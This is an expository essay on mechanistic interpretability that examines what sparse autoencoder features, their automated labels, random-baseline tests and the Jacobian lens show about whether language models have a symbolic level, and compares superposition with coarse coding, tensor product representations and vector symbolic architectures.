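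Even when researchers know the true directions, a claim of recovery can be weak. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that researchers usually count a direction as recovered if some dictionary entry has a high enough cosine similarity to it, typically ignoring the sign. An entry pointing in exactly the opposite direction would therefore pass, even though a ReLU encoder that used the entry's direction and no bias would leave the entry at 0 whenever the feature was present.

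### The dictionaries of 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Before turning to sparse autoencoders, researchers considered training networks without superposition, hoping that each neuron would then stand for one thing. This did not work, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each determine a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts perfectly in A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The neuron that mixes two contexts therefore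 gives better predictions, even without superposition.

The team turned to SAEs instead and trained them on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 features most closely. One of its features responded to Arabic script, which no individual neuron did. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the transformer became worse at predicting Arabic text.

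Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer on the same data from different random starting weights. Its dictionary contained a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of a feature in the first model's dictionary. They took such matches to suggest that features exist in some sense beyond individual models, but remained agnostic about whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

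Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a large model by applying it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of the 34 million features in their largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were not active on any of 10 million tokens. This left roughly 12 million in use. On average, the active features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors.

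The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from this dictionary. Holding it at a high value amounts to adding a large multiple of its direction to the activation vector. The model then generated text identifying itself as the bridge, which is better evidence that the feature represents the bridge than the label alone. The SAE was trained only to reconstruct activation vectors, without information about how its directions affect the model's output, so the effect might not have matched the label.

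Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Concepts common in the training text were much more likely to have their own feature. The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept without its own feature, because several broader features can identify it together. In the researchers' example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City.

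### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Training has become more efficient since then. Up to 90% of a TopK autoencoder's features can be dead at large widths, but better starting weights and an additional loss term reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. Researchers can also use ready-made dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders that covers every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

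Shi and colleagues describe several newer designs. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs each vector several times, using increasingly large portions of its dictionary, so that the early entries remain general. End-to-end training optimizes a dictionary to minimize the change in the transformer's output when the reconstruction replaces the original vector. Transcoders, which reproduce a component's output instead of its input, have become a common alternative for tracing how a model reaches its output. Comparisons between designs often conflict because they use different training and evaluation procedures.

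Researchers have also become more careful about what they claim. Shi and colleagues call the entries of a dictionary "latents", because a study has to establish whether they match the model's features. They separate the claim that a method has identified the true directions from three others: that the reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour, that the model uses a given direction, and that an account in terms of features predicts the results of new interventions. The Gemma Scope paper likewise warned that many latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not establish that 30 million features exist.

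### From sparse features to a symbolic level

The best argument that these results support a symbolic level starts with a reason to expect meaningful directions. Klindt and colleagues assume that a network's data arise from a set of underlying variables, such as whether a scene contains an elephant. They argue that a network trained to classify the data has to represent these variables, up to a linear transformation, and that sparse coding can then recover them. The theorem behind the first claim assumes as many dimensions as variables, whereas in superposition there are more variables than dimensions. But if the theorem were extended to cover transformers, a transformer's features would be variables in the world that it had to learn in order to do its task.

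If the recovery conditions also held, the dictionary would not depend on the analyst, because anyone who looked for a sparse description of the activations would find the same directions, apart from their order and scale. Transformers trained from different starting points could also share features, as the matching Arabic features suggest. Because only a few hundred of the millions of features are active on a token, each activation vector would reduce to a short list of active features and their strengths. Such a list is much closer to an expression made of discrete symbols than to a vector with thousands of non-zero entries.

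Dictionary features can be abstract, and the model's behaviour can depend on them as their labels suggest. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to many kinds of errors in code, in several programming languages, but not to typos in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues raised its activation on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they lowered its activation on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault.

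Another feature responds to the names of functions that add numbers. It was active on a function named "bar" when "bar" added numbers but not when it multiplied them, and it remained active when "bar" only called another function that added. When the researchers activated this feature on code that contained no addition, the model acted as if it had to add. Newell and Simon required some expressions in a symbol system to designate processes that the system can carry out, and this feature comes close to designating one.

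Later components receive no information about a token except its activation vector. If the list of features determined everything in that vector that affected later computation, the transformer's laws could be stated in terms of which features, at what strengths, lead to which others. These exact laws would relate concepts to concepts, even if individual units had no conceptual meaning. This would contradict Smolensky's approximation thesis, which holds that laws at the conceptual level are only approximate.

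## Whether individual features have conceptual meanings

Exact laws relating features to one another would contradict Smolensky only if the features' labels were accurate. If a researcher labels a dictionary feature "watermelon", the label implies that the feature is active only on text about watermelons (precision) and on all such text (sensitivity). It also implies that changing the feature's value changes the model's behaviour in the way that information about watermelons would.

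Precision and sensitivity concern the information a feature carries, while the effect on behaviour concerns whether the model uses that information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, insist on distinguishing the two because a network can carry information that doesn't affect its behaviour. They add that an intervention may show that a component matters without showing what it does. When researchers remove an attention head, for example, later components can partly make up for the loss, so the measured effect also depends on the rest of the model. A claim about a component's role should therefore predict which quantities later in the model will change under an intervention and which will stay the same.

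### What automated labelling measures

Dictionaries are too large for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models to write and test the labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, followed a common procedure. They showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages on which a feature was most active and asked for a short description. They then gave the description to a separate instance of GPT-4o-mini, along with 100 passages. Half of these activated the feature at varying strengths, and the other half were random passages that did not. The second instance had to guess which passages activated the feature. The feature's score was the share of correct guesses, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

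This score penalizes imprecision. If the "watermelon" feature is also active on tax forms, the model will wrongly predict that it is inactive on them. But the score barely penalizes a lack of sensitivity. Suppose that 1,000 of a million passages are about watermelons, and the feature is active on only 200 of those. A random sample of 50 passages on which the feature is inactive will contain, on average, 0.04 of the 800 it missed. The feature can therefore get a nearly perfect score while missing most of the text its label describes.

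Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested sensitivity directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones without seeing a label for the feature. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. Most features in a dictionary of about a million entries for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, scored well. However, of 1,347 features with a labelling score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, including 23 at 0.2 or lower.

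To check whether the new passages were just poor imitations, the team showed human judges 62 that had failed to activate their features. The judges rated 79% of these "indistinguishable" from the original examples and only one "unrelated". They rated a similar share, 83%, of the passages that did activate the features "indistinguishable".

These failures affect about 6% of the well-labelled features, so they do not show that labels are generally wrong. But Tian and colleagues could test only common features that stayed active when they shortened the surrounding text, which excluded 79% of features in the largest dictionaries. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those of a million. The test can also miss failures. If a "watermelon" feature responds only to recipes, all of its examples will be recipes, so the imitations will be recipes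 too. The feature could have a sensitivity of 1 and still miss every passage about growing watermelons.

Precision and sensitivity cannot distinguish a feature that is sometimes wrong from one whose meaning differs from its label. If a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" is active on text about another bridge, it might be misrepresenting that bridge, or it might represent a broader category. The model's subsequent output is better evidence. If the model goes on to place the other bridge in San Francisco, that is some reason to call the activation an error.

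### Random baselines

Good labels would be weak evidence that features represent learned concepts if features from an untrained network received equally good labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. They scored each label by having a language model use it to judge whether marked words in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped at every layer they tested.

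In a control, the team replaced the vector for every word with fresh noise each time the word occurred, so the network's states carried no consistent information about the text. The scores were then close to chance, which shows that the scoring procedure did not simply accept every label. A randomized transformer, by contrast, still gives each word a consistent starting vector, and its later states can preserve the differences between words. The label "the word *salt*" may therefore be accurate for a feature even though the network has learned nothing about salt. Such a network cannot use the information to predict text, so its features can be precise without having any useful role.

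Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activations were spread over different words, and here they did find a difference that was not visible in the scores. In the trained models, features became less tied to single words in later layers, as one would expect if the models were forming more abstract categories. In the randomized models, most features continued to respond to one word or a few. An accurate label such as "errors in code" is therefore better evidence of learned content than an equally accurate label that names a single word, but both count equally toward an average labelling score.

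Other comparisons also favour trained networks. Bricken and colleagues found that labelling scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random networks in small Pythia models than in large ones. Karvonen and others found in 2024 that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest text differs from chess because its concepts are already sparse. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and has a distinctive meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

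Korznikov and colleagues kept the transformer intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They first created artificial 100-dimensional activation vectors, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 possible features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true feature directions, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, a TopK autoencoder, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9%, while the other three still recovered almost none.

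They then trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In the second, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, the encoder was random and fixed, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. Labels scored 0.88 on average for the version with slightly adjustable directions and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

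That result is weaker evidence against conceptual meanings than it appears. Gemma's activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with almost any other direction. Training could also change the encoder, which determines when a feature is active and hence what label it gets. The fixed random encoder is a stricter test of labels, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Training therefore improves the match between features and describable properties of text.

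The fully random decoder did better on another standard test. For each of several concepts, such as a person's profession or the topic of a news story, researchers picked the one feature that best separated examples with the concept from those without it. At one level of sparsity, this feature identified the concept with an accuracy of 0.70 in both the random-decoder SAE and the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They think an SAE that clearly outperformed the random versions would provide better evidence of real features.

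### Features and concepts

A feature may pass tests of precision, sensitivity and effect without representing a concept. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "concept" for something that can be part of a proposition. For example, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge is part of the proposition that the bridge is large. He recommends "feature" as the neutral term. A feature may correspond to a concept, a whole proposition, an attitude such as uncertainty, or a property of the model itself.

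His example of the last kind is a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet that he describes as active when the model is being sycophantic. A person can flatter others without thinking about flattery, or even without having the concept. The feature might therefore be part of a disposition to flatter, which an observer calls "sycophancy". Alternatively, it might be the model's representation of the goal of being sycophantic. Steering cannot easily distinguish these possibilities, because strengthening either the disposition or the goal would produce more flattery. A better test would be whether the same feature helps the model judge if someone else's letter is sycophantic. A concept should be usable for both flattering and recognizing flattery, whereas a disposition to flatter would not by itself help with recognition.

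This matters for Smolensky's claim because a description of the model in terms of its dispositions could be accurate without being at the conceptual level. Chalmers also points out that a list of active concepts does not amount to a thought. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

### Printed words and the parts of meanings

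Grindrod argues that features which add up to a word's activation vector are not thereby parts of the word's meaning. For example, an SAE might rebuild the vector for "king" from features labelled "masculine", "royal" and "leader". On what Grindrod calls the feature composition view, which he rejects, the meaning of "king" would then consist of these three meanings in certain amounts. By analogy, suppose every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten columns of equal width. Many strips from different words would be identical, and one could rebuild the words by combining strips. Words that share a strip have something in common, but it depends on the font and the positions of the cuts, not on what the words mean.

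He admits that labels count for something, since strips of paper do not respond to recognizable topics. So he looks at what the labels say. In the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, the narrator describes himself as growing grim about the mouth. For the word "growing", the dictionary from Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer had four noticeably active features:

| Label written by a person | Activation, as a percentage of the feature's maximum |
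|---|---|
| "grow" or "grown" | 45 |
| Words predicting "me", "myself" or "I" | 15 |
| Words ending in "-ing" | 12 |
| Physical or bodily verbs | 8 |

Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually clean, and the features do fit the sentence. The automated label for the last feature mentioned physical force or effort, which seems wrong for growing grim, but its strongest examples were verbs applied to parts of the body, such as flaring nostrils. But the features don't look like a definition of "growing". One supplies nearly all of the word's core meaning, while the others describe its grammar, what is likely to follow it, and its connection with the body. Randomly chosen features from larger dictionaries were often very specific, with labels such as "references to air conditioning systems", and did not look like a basic vocabulary for building other meanings.

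The "growing" example also resembles what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the residuum problem. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, that extra part should be a possible meaning in its own right. But whatever distinguishes red from other colours seems to apply only to coloured things, which makes "coloured" redundant. Features add another difficulty because they vary in strength. One can halve the "royal" component of the vector for "king", but it is hard to say what being half as royal would mean.

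Grindrod does not endorse a solution. One possible reply is that a feature's strength may measure how relevant a property is to predicting the text, rather than how much of the property something has. A king's royal status, for example, can be more relevant in one sentence than in another. This would explain the graded values but would not make the features parts of a definition. Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units on a par with words. The residuum problem therefore counts against treating features as the basic parts of word meanings, but leaves open whether each feature has a conceptual meaning.

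### Whether interventions defeat the analogy

The analogy depends on the strips having no consistent effect on a reader's understanding. If one strip always contained the ending "-ed", and adding it to a word reliably made readers take the word as past tense, it would be reasonable to say that the strip meant something. Some features have such effects, such as the addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which made the model act as if it had to add. Grindrod accepts that successful steering suggests a causal role, but notes that steering usually requires activations above the normal range and often makes the model produce nonsense.

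Some successful interventions provide much weaker evidence. Korznikov and colleagues used RAVEL, a test of whether an intervention can change one fact about a subject without changing others. For example, researchers might copy some of the feature values for "Tokyo" into the model's representation of "Paris". The intervention succeeds if the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The fully trained SAE scored about 0.72–0.74, but an SAE with random decoder directions, which are as arbitrary as Grindrod's cuts, still scored 0.57–0.62.

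Dictionaries of random directions can succeed because training selects which feature values the test copies, and the encoder has been trained to combine the random directions usefully. A well-chosen group of features can therefore change the right fact even if no feature in it represents a country. To answer the analogy, researchers need to change a single feature, preferably within its normal range, and get the effect expected from its label in many different contexts. The addition feature is a promising case, but the RAVEL scores cannot show that features in general meet this standard.

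### Directions for words a model could say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces another method, the Jacobian lens, which finds meaningful directions without an SAE. It assigns a direction to each item in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation vector in that direction would, on average, make the model more likely to produce that item now or later.

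To calculate these directions, researchers measure how small changes to each number in the activation vector affect each number in the final vectors at the current and later tokens. They average these effects over a thousand prompts and collect them in a matrix J. If u is the vector the model uses to score the word "spider" at the output, the direction for "spider" at this layer is:

v = Jᵀu

Here Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The dot product v · x estimates how strongly the activation vector x disposes the model to output "spider" in general, rather than in the current sentence. The averaging matters because a direction could affect the word in one sentence without representing anything the model could express in words elsewhere.

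Researchers label an SAE's directions after training, usually from the inputs that activate them. The Jacobian lens instead starts with a word and finds a direction for it based on effects on the output. The researchers suggest that if activation vectors are sparse sums of model features, the lens directions would be a small subset of those features, with one for each vocabulary item. They can also approximate an SAE feature's direction as a sum of a few lens directions, which describes the feature without relying on its activating examples. Agreement between this description and the automated label would support both.

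The lens directions cannot replace a dictionary. Sums of up to about 25 of them accounted for no more than 10% of the variance in the activation vectors, so they miss most of what the model represents. The basic method also has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to name.

These directions affect what the model says largely by definition. More informative experiments tested whether changing a direction also changed the model's inferences. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team swapped the "spider" component with the "ant" component, the model answered "6". Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, these swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5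 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way also changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such relations, involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Because the effect depends on the question, this is closer to how a concept works than steering a model towards one topic is. The exchange worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, either because the model calculates with small numbers in some other way or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

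After reading a Spanish passage, the model could name its language or a famous author who wrote in it. When the team exchanged "Spanish" for "French", the model called the passage French and named Victor Hugo. Other tasks did not depend on the exchanged directions. The model still continued the passage in Spanish and detected when it contained a French sentence, so it must have used information about the language in some form that the exchange did not change.

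Smolensky would expect fluent continuation to depend on patterns with no simple conceptual description, and this experiment is consistent with that. The spider question is harder to fit into his account. The model did not write out any steps, so the inference took place within the processing he called intuitive, yet one intermediate step was a direction with an ordinary conceptual meaning. A rule relating kinds of animals to numbers of legs would describe part of this process. Such rules are so far only approximate, since the exchanges failed on 30% of such questions even in Sonnet 4.5. The lens, rather than the model, may have caused some of these failures.

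## Superposition, tensor products and earlier distributed codes compared

A sum of feature directions records which features are active and how strongly, but not how they relate to each other. In the 1980s, connectionists were already looking for ways to store structured content in a single vector. Two of their solutions, coarse coding and tensor products, help show what superposition adds and leaves out.

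### Distributed and coarse codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) begins with local codes, which give each entity its own unit. These codes are easy to understand because the network's structure mirrors that of what it stores, but they become inefficient when entities consist of recurring parts. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* gives the example of a big, yellow Volkswagen. A local code needs a unit for this exact combination, so someone has to set one aside in advance or the network has to create one on the fly.

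Coarse coding instead distributes each entity over many units. Each unit has a receptive field, the set of items it responds to:

activity of unit i = 1 if any stored item lies in its receptive field, otherwise 0

To find out whether the network is storing an item, one checks whether all of that item's units are on.

Large, overlapping fields can make this code more precise. Suppose the items are positions in a k-dimensional space. If n units divide the space into separate regions, the number of positions they can distinguish along each dimension grows as n^(1/k). In a plane, 100 units distinguish only 10 rows and 10 columns. With overlapping fields of radius r, this number grows as n × r^(k−1), so doubling the radius in a plane doubles the precision. This works only if the network stores few items at once and they are far enough apart. Otherwise, different sets of items can switch on the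 same units.

Coarse codes can also have more possible items than units. Touretzky and Hinton built a memory for triples of letters in which each unit had a list of six letters for each position. A unit responded to any triple whose three letters were all on the corresponding lists, so it responded to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 triples. An alphabet of 25 letters has 15,625 possible triples. With 2,000 such units, each triple would activate about 28 units on average.

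### The binding problem

Suppose a network has four units, for "cats", "dogs", "subject" and "object". "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both switch on all four. The active units show which animals and which positions occur, but not which animal is in which position, which is known as the binding problem.

Adding vectors leads to the same problem. Let cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1), and leave out "chase", which is the same in both sentences:

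cats + dogs = (1, 1) = dogs + cats

Adding a vector for "subject" and another for "object" does not help, because both sentences would again contain the same four vectors. McCoy and colleagues note that order matters just as much in arithmetic, logic and computer code. For example, 4 − 7 is not 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" does not mean "if Q, then P".

A transformer has a separate vector for each token, so it can partly avoid the problem by keeping "cats" and "dogs" apart. But the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence often captures the content of the whole sentence, so the model needs some way to bind words to positions within that vector.

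One solution is conjunctive coding, in which units respond to combinations. The past-tense network that Smolensky discussed in 1988 had units that each represented a sound feature between two particular neighbours. Another solution uses timing, so that the units for "cats" fire in step with the unit for "subject", and the units for "dogs" fire in step with the unit for "object". Tesar and Smolensky (1994) argue in *Synchronous Firing Variable Binding is a Tensor Product Representation* that this amounts to a tensor product in which moments in time serve as role vectors.

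### Tensor products and unbinding

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gives a general method for binding. It divides a structure into fillers, such as "cats", and roles, such as "subject". A tensor product representation (TPR) multiplies each filler vector f with its role vector r and adds the results:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The tensor product f ⊗ r is a matrix of all the products of one number from f and one from r. Let subject = (1, 0) and object = (0.6, 0.8). Then cats ⊗ subject has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), while dogs ⊗ object has the rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The two word orders now give different matrices:

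| Sentence | Plain sum | First row of T | Second row of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Dogs chase cats | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |

Recovering a filler from T is called unbinding. To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", one might take the dot product of each row with the subject vector. This gives (1, 0.6), which is "cats" plus some of "dogs", because the two role vectors overlap. What is needed is a vector u whose dot product is 1 with "subject" and 0 with "object". The vector u = (1, −0.75) meets both conditions:

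subject · u = 1 × 1 + 0 × (−0.75) = 1

object · u = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0

The dot products of the unbinding vector for "subject" with the two rows of T are 1 and 0, so the result is (1, 0), or "cats". For "dogs chase cats", they are 0 and 1, which gives "dogs". The unbinding vector for "object" is (0, 1.25), and it recovers the other animal in each case.

Every role has such a vector if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A role space with ten dimensions allows exact unbinding for at most ten roles. Unbinding is also more sensitive to errors in T when roles point in similar directions. The unbinding vectors have a length of 1.25 at a cosine similarity of 0.6, but at 0.99 their length is about 7 and they can enlarge errors by the same factor. If there are too many roles for exact unbinding, each recovered filler contains traces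 of others. In an earlier paper on the method, Smolensky (1987) wrote that it "saturates gracefully" as structures grow.

If the fillers and roles are distributed patterns, each number in T combines a feature of the filler with a feature of the role. If each filler and each role has its own unit, T has a separate unit for each pairing, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", so local conjunctive codes are a special case of TPRs. A TPR can also use a whole structure as a filler, as in "Mary knows that cats chase dogs", but each level of nesting multiplies the representation by another role vector, making it ten times as large if role vectors have ten numbers.

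### Superposed sparse features

With superposed features, an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of more directions than it has dimensions:

x ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

In the literature on tensor products, "superposition" usually just means adding vectors, even if they are perpendicular and no more numerous than the dimensions.

Shi and colleagues define a feature's capacity as the fourth power of its direction's length, divided by the sum of its squared dot products with every direction, including its own. For three directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, effectively two-thirds of a dimension, and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. For some families of sparse true-or-false tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers.

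The formula for superposed features contains no roles, but a sparse code can mimic binding if each combination has its own feature. To calculate the value of "cats-as-subject" from T, one unbinds the subject and takes the dot product of the result with "cats":

| Feature | Value for "cats chase dogs" | Value for "dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Cats-as-subject | 1 | 0 |
| Dogs-as-subject | 0 | 1 |
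| Cats-as-object | 0 | 1 |
| Dogs-as-object | 1 | 0 |

These four values distinguish the sentences without any binding operation. But if the features are atomic, "cats-as-subject" and "cats-as-object" share only part of their labels. In a TPR, their relationship follows from how they are built. The dot product of two bindings is the dot product of their fillers times the dot product of their roles, so "cats-as-subject" overlaps with "cats-as-object" by 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 and with "dogs-as-object" by 0 × 0.6 = 0.

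Atomic features also require a model to learn more vectors. With 10,000 nouns and 20 roles, an atomic code needs 200,000 directions, one for each noun-role pair, while a TPR needs 10,020 vectors, one for each noun and each role. If sentences can be three levels deep, there are 20³ = 8,000 positions, and the atomic code needs 80 million directions. The TPR still needs only 10,020 vectors, although the matrix it produces is much larger.

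McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to use atomic features for every pair, because they would have to learn so many concepts. For simple sentences, the number alone does not rule out atomic features, since the SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries and superposition allows far more directions than dimensions. The difficulty grows with nesting and with rare combinations, because a model that learned each pair separately would have no basis for representing a pair it had never seen.

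| | Coarse code | Tensor product representation | Superposed sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Which items are present | Which filler has which role | How strongly each feature is present |
| How to read it | Check whether all of an item's units are on | Multiply by the role's unbinding vector | Apply an encoder with a threshold, or search for a sparse solution |
| What limits capacity | The number of items stored at once and their distance from one another | The number of independent roles and the depth of nesting | The number of features active at once |
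| What interferes | Stored items that together switch on all of an absent item's units | Fillers of overlapping roles, if unbinding is not exact | Active features with overlapping directions |

### Vector symbolic architectures

Vector symbolic architectures are a family of codes that bind fillers to roles and add the results. Most of them avoid the growth of tensor products by keeping each binding the same size as the vectors that go into it. In Multiply-Add-Permute, for example, binding multiplies the matching entries of two vectors. *A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture* (2024) points out that this is just the diagonal of the tensor product. For a filler (a₁, a₂) and a role (b₁, b₂), the result is:

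(a₁b₁, a₂b₂)

Holographic Reduced Representations, which Tony Plate developed in the early 1990s, use circular convolution instead. This adds up the entries of the tensor product along its diagonals, each of which wraps around at the edge of the matrix, as *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) explains:

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)

In both cases, every number in the result is a weighted sum of products of one number from the filler and one from the role. The tensor product contains all of these products, so a fixed linear map can turn it into either result. Because the map is linear, one can apply it to each binding separately or to their sum. McCoy and colleagues therefore treat the major vector symbolic architectures as special cases of a linearly transformed TPR:

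x = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here W is a matrix that acts on the entries of the tensor product, written as one list, and b is a constant vector. McCoy and colleagues also need W to compare TPRs with real networks. An activation vector with 127 numbers, for example, cannot be rearranged into a matrix with several rows and columns, because 127 is prime. The same structure may also be present in a rotated or stretched form. The derivation does not fit every code equally well. Context-Dependent Thinning, for example, begins binding by combining binary vectors with a logical "or", which is not linear.

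*Geometric Analogue of Holographic Reduced Representation* (2007) calls convolutions "basis-dependent lossy compressions of the tensor product". The tensor product of two 1,000-number vectors has a million entries, while their circular convolution has 1,000. If the vectors for "cats" and "subject" are both (1, 0), and those for "dogs" and "object" are both (0, 1), circular convolution gives (1, 0) for both "cats as subject" and "dogs as object". Long random vectors make such collisions unlikely, but unbinding still returns a noisy copy of the filler. *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015) describes a "cleanup step" that identifies the filler from this copy.

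In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), McCoy and others compared these operations as models of the hidden states of small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Tensor products worked well when fillers and roles had 20 numbers each, but the other two operations did not. With 60 numbers each, multiplying the matching entries worked about as well as the tensor product, while the model using circular convolution learned only one of two suitable sets of roles. Since W can produce any of these codes, finding that a linearly transformed TPR fits a network well does not show which code the network uses.

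### Deriving interpretability methods from fillers and roles

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, claim that filler-role structure explains why several interpretability methods, including SAEs, work. They trained encoders of the form above to reproduce networks' internal states from hand-labelled fillers and roles. Some were small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. The others were three language models and three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. All six received sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with subjects and objects drawn from 77 occupations and a choice of five verbs.

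The encoders explained 90–94% of the variance in the embedding models' sentence vectors, but only 64–74% of the variance in the language models' vectors for the final full stop. Zhang and McCoy suggest this may be because language models are not trained to make that vector represent the sentence.

From each encoder, Zhang and McCoy then derived versions of four common methods:

- **Analogies.** Changing "doctor" to "lawyer" as the subject should always add W((lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject), whatever the rest of the sentence contains. This explains why one can add the difference between two sentences to a third. Analogies that used the predicted difference were at least as accurate as ordinary ones.
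- **Linear probes.** A probe predicts a property from an activation vector by means of a linear map. Zhang and McCoy constructed probes by approximately inverting W, unbinding a role and comparing the result with each filler. These probes often failed where trained ones did. For the first digit in a network that reversed sequences, the trained probe was 59% accurate and the constructed one 57%.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** Each feature performs the calculation shown above for "cats-as-subject", followed by a ReLU. The constructed SAEs had 159 features: 77 for subjects, 77 for objects and 5 for verbs. They explained 96% of the variance on average, and a feature was more active on a random sentence with its word in the right role than on one without it 95–100% of the time.
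- **Activation patching.** This replaces an activation vector from one run with the corresponding vector from another. Zhang and McCoy instead kept one vector and changed its subject by adding a predicted difference. The effects on three language models' answers correlated almost perfectly with those of ordinary patching.

The derivations show that SAEs can work if a model uses tensor products, but not that tensor products are the reason they work, because atomic features would explain the same four results. If "doctor-as-subject" and "lawyer-as-subject" each had a fixed direction, their difference would also be the same in every sentence, and a probe could detect either one.

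The encoders could also imitate an atomic code. Their word vectors had 128 or 256 dimensions and their role vectors had 4, so the vectors for all 82 words and 3 roles could be linearly independent. The products of these vectors would then be independent too, and W could map each word-role pair to any direction. A TPR would not save parameters in this experiment, because W had at least 512 columns, while an atomic dictionary needs only 159 directions of the same length. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that encoders of this kind can end up treating pairs as atomic.

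A better test is whether the encoder can predict pairs that were absent from its training data, which it could not do if each pair had its own arbitrary direction. Zhang and McCoy withheld one digit at each position when training the encoders for the recurrent networks. Given the encoder's vectors for sequences with at least one withheld pair, the networks still produced the right output 94% of the time on average. But most of these sequences would contain only one withheld pair, and a decoder with information about which digit was unplaced could put it in the only remaining gap. For the embedding models, the encoders explained 95% of the variance for sentences with a withheld noun-role pair and 97% for other sentences. This could partly reflect something a noun contributes in every role. Zhang and McCoy did not report this test for the language models. McCoy and colleagues withheld several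 pairs at once, which makes guessing by elimination much harder.

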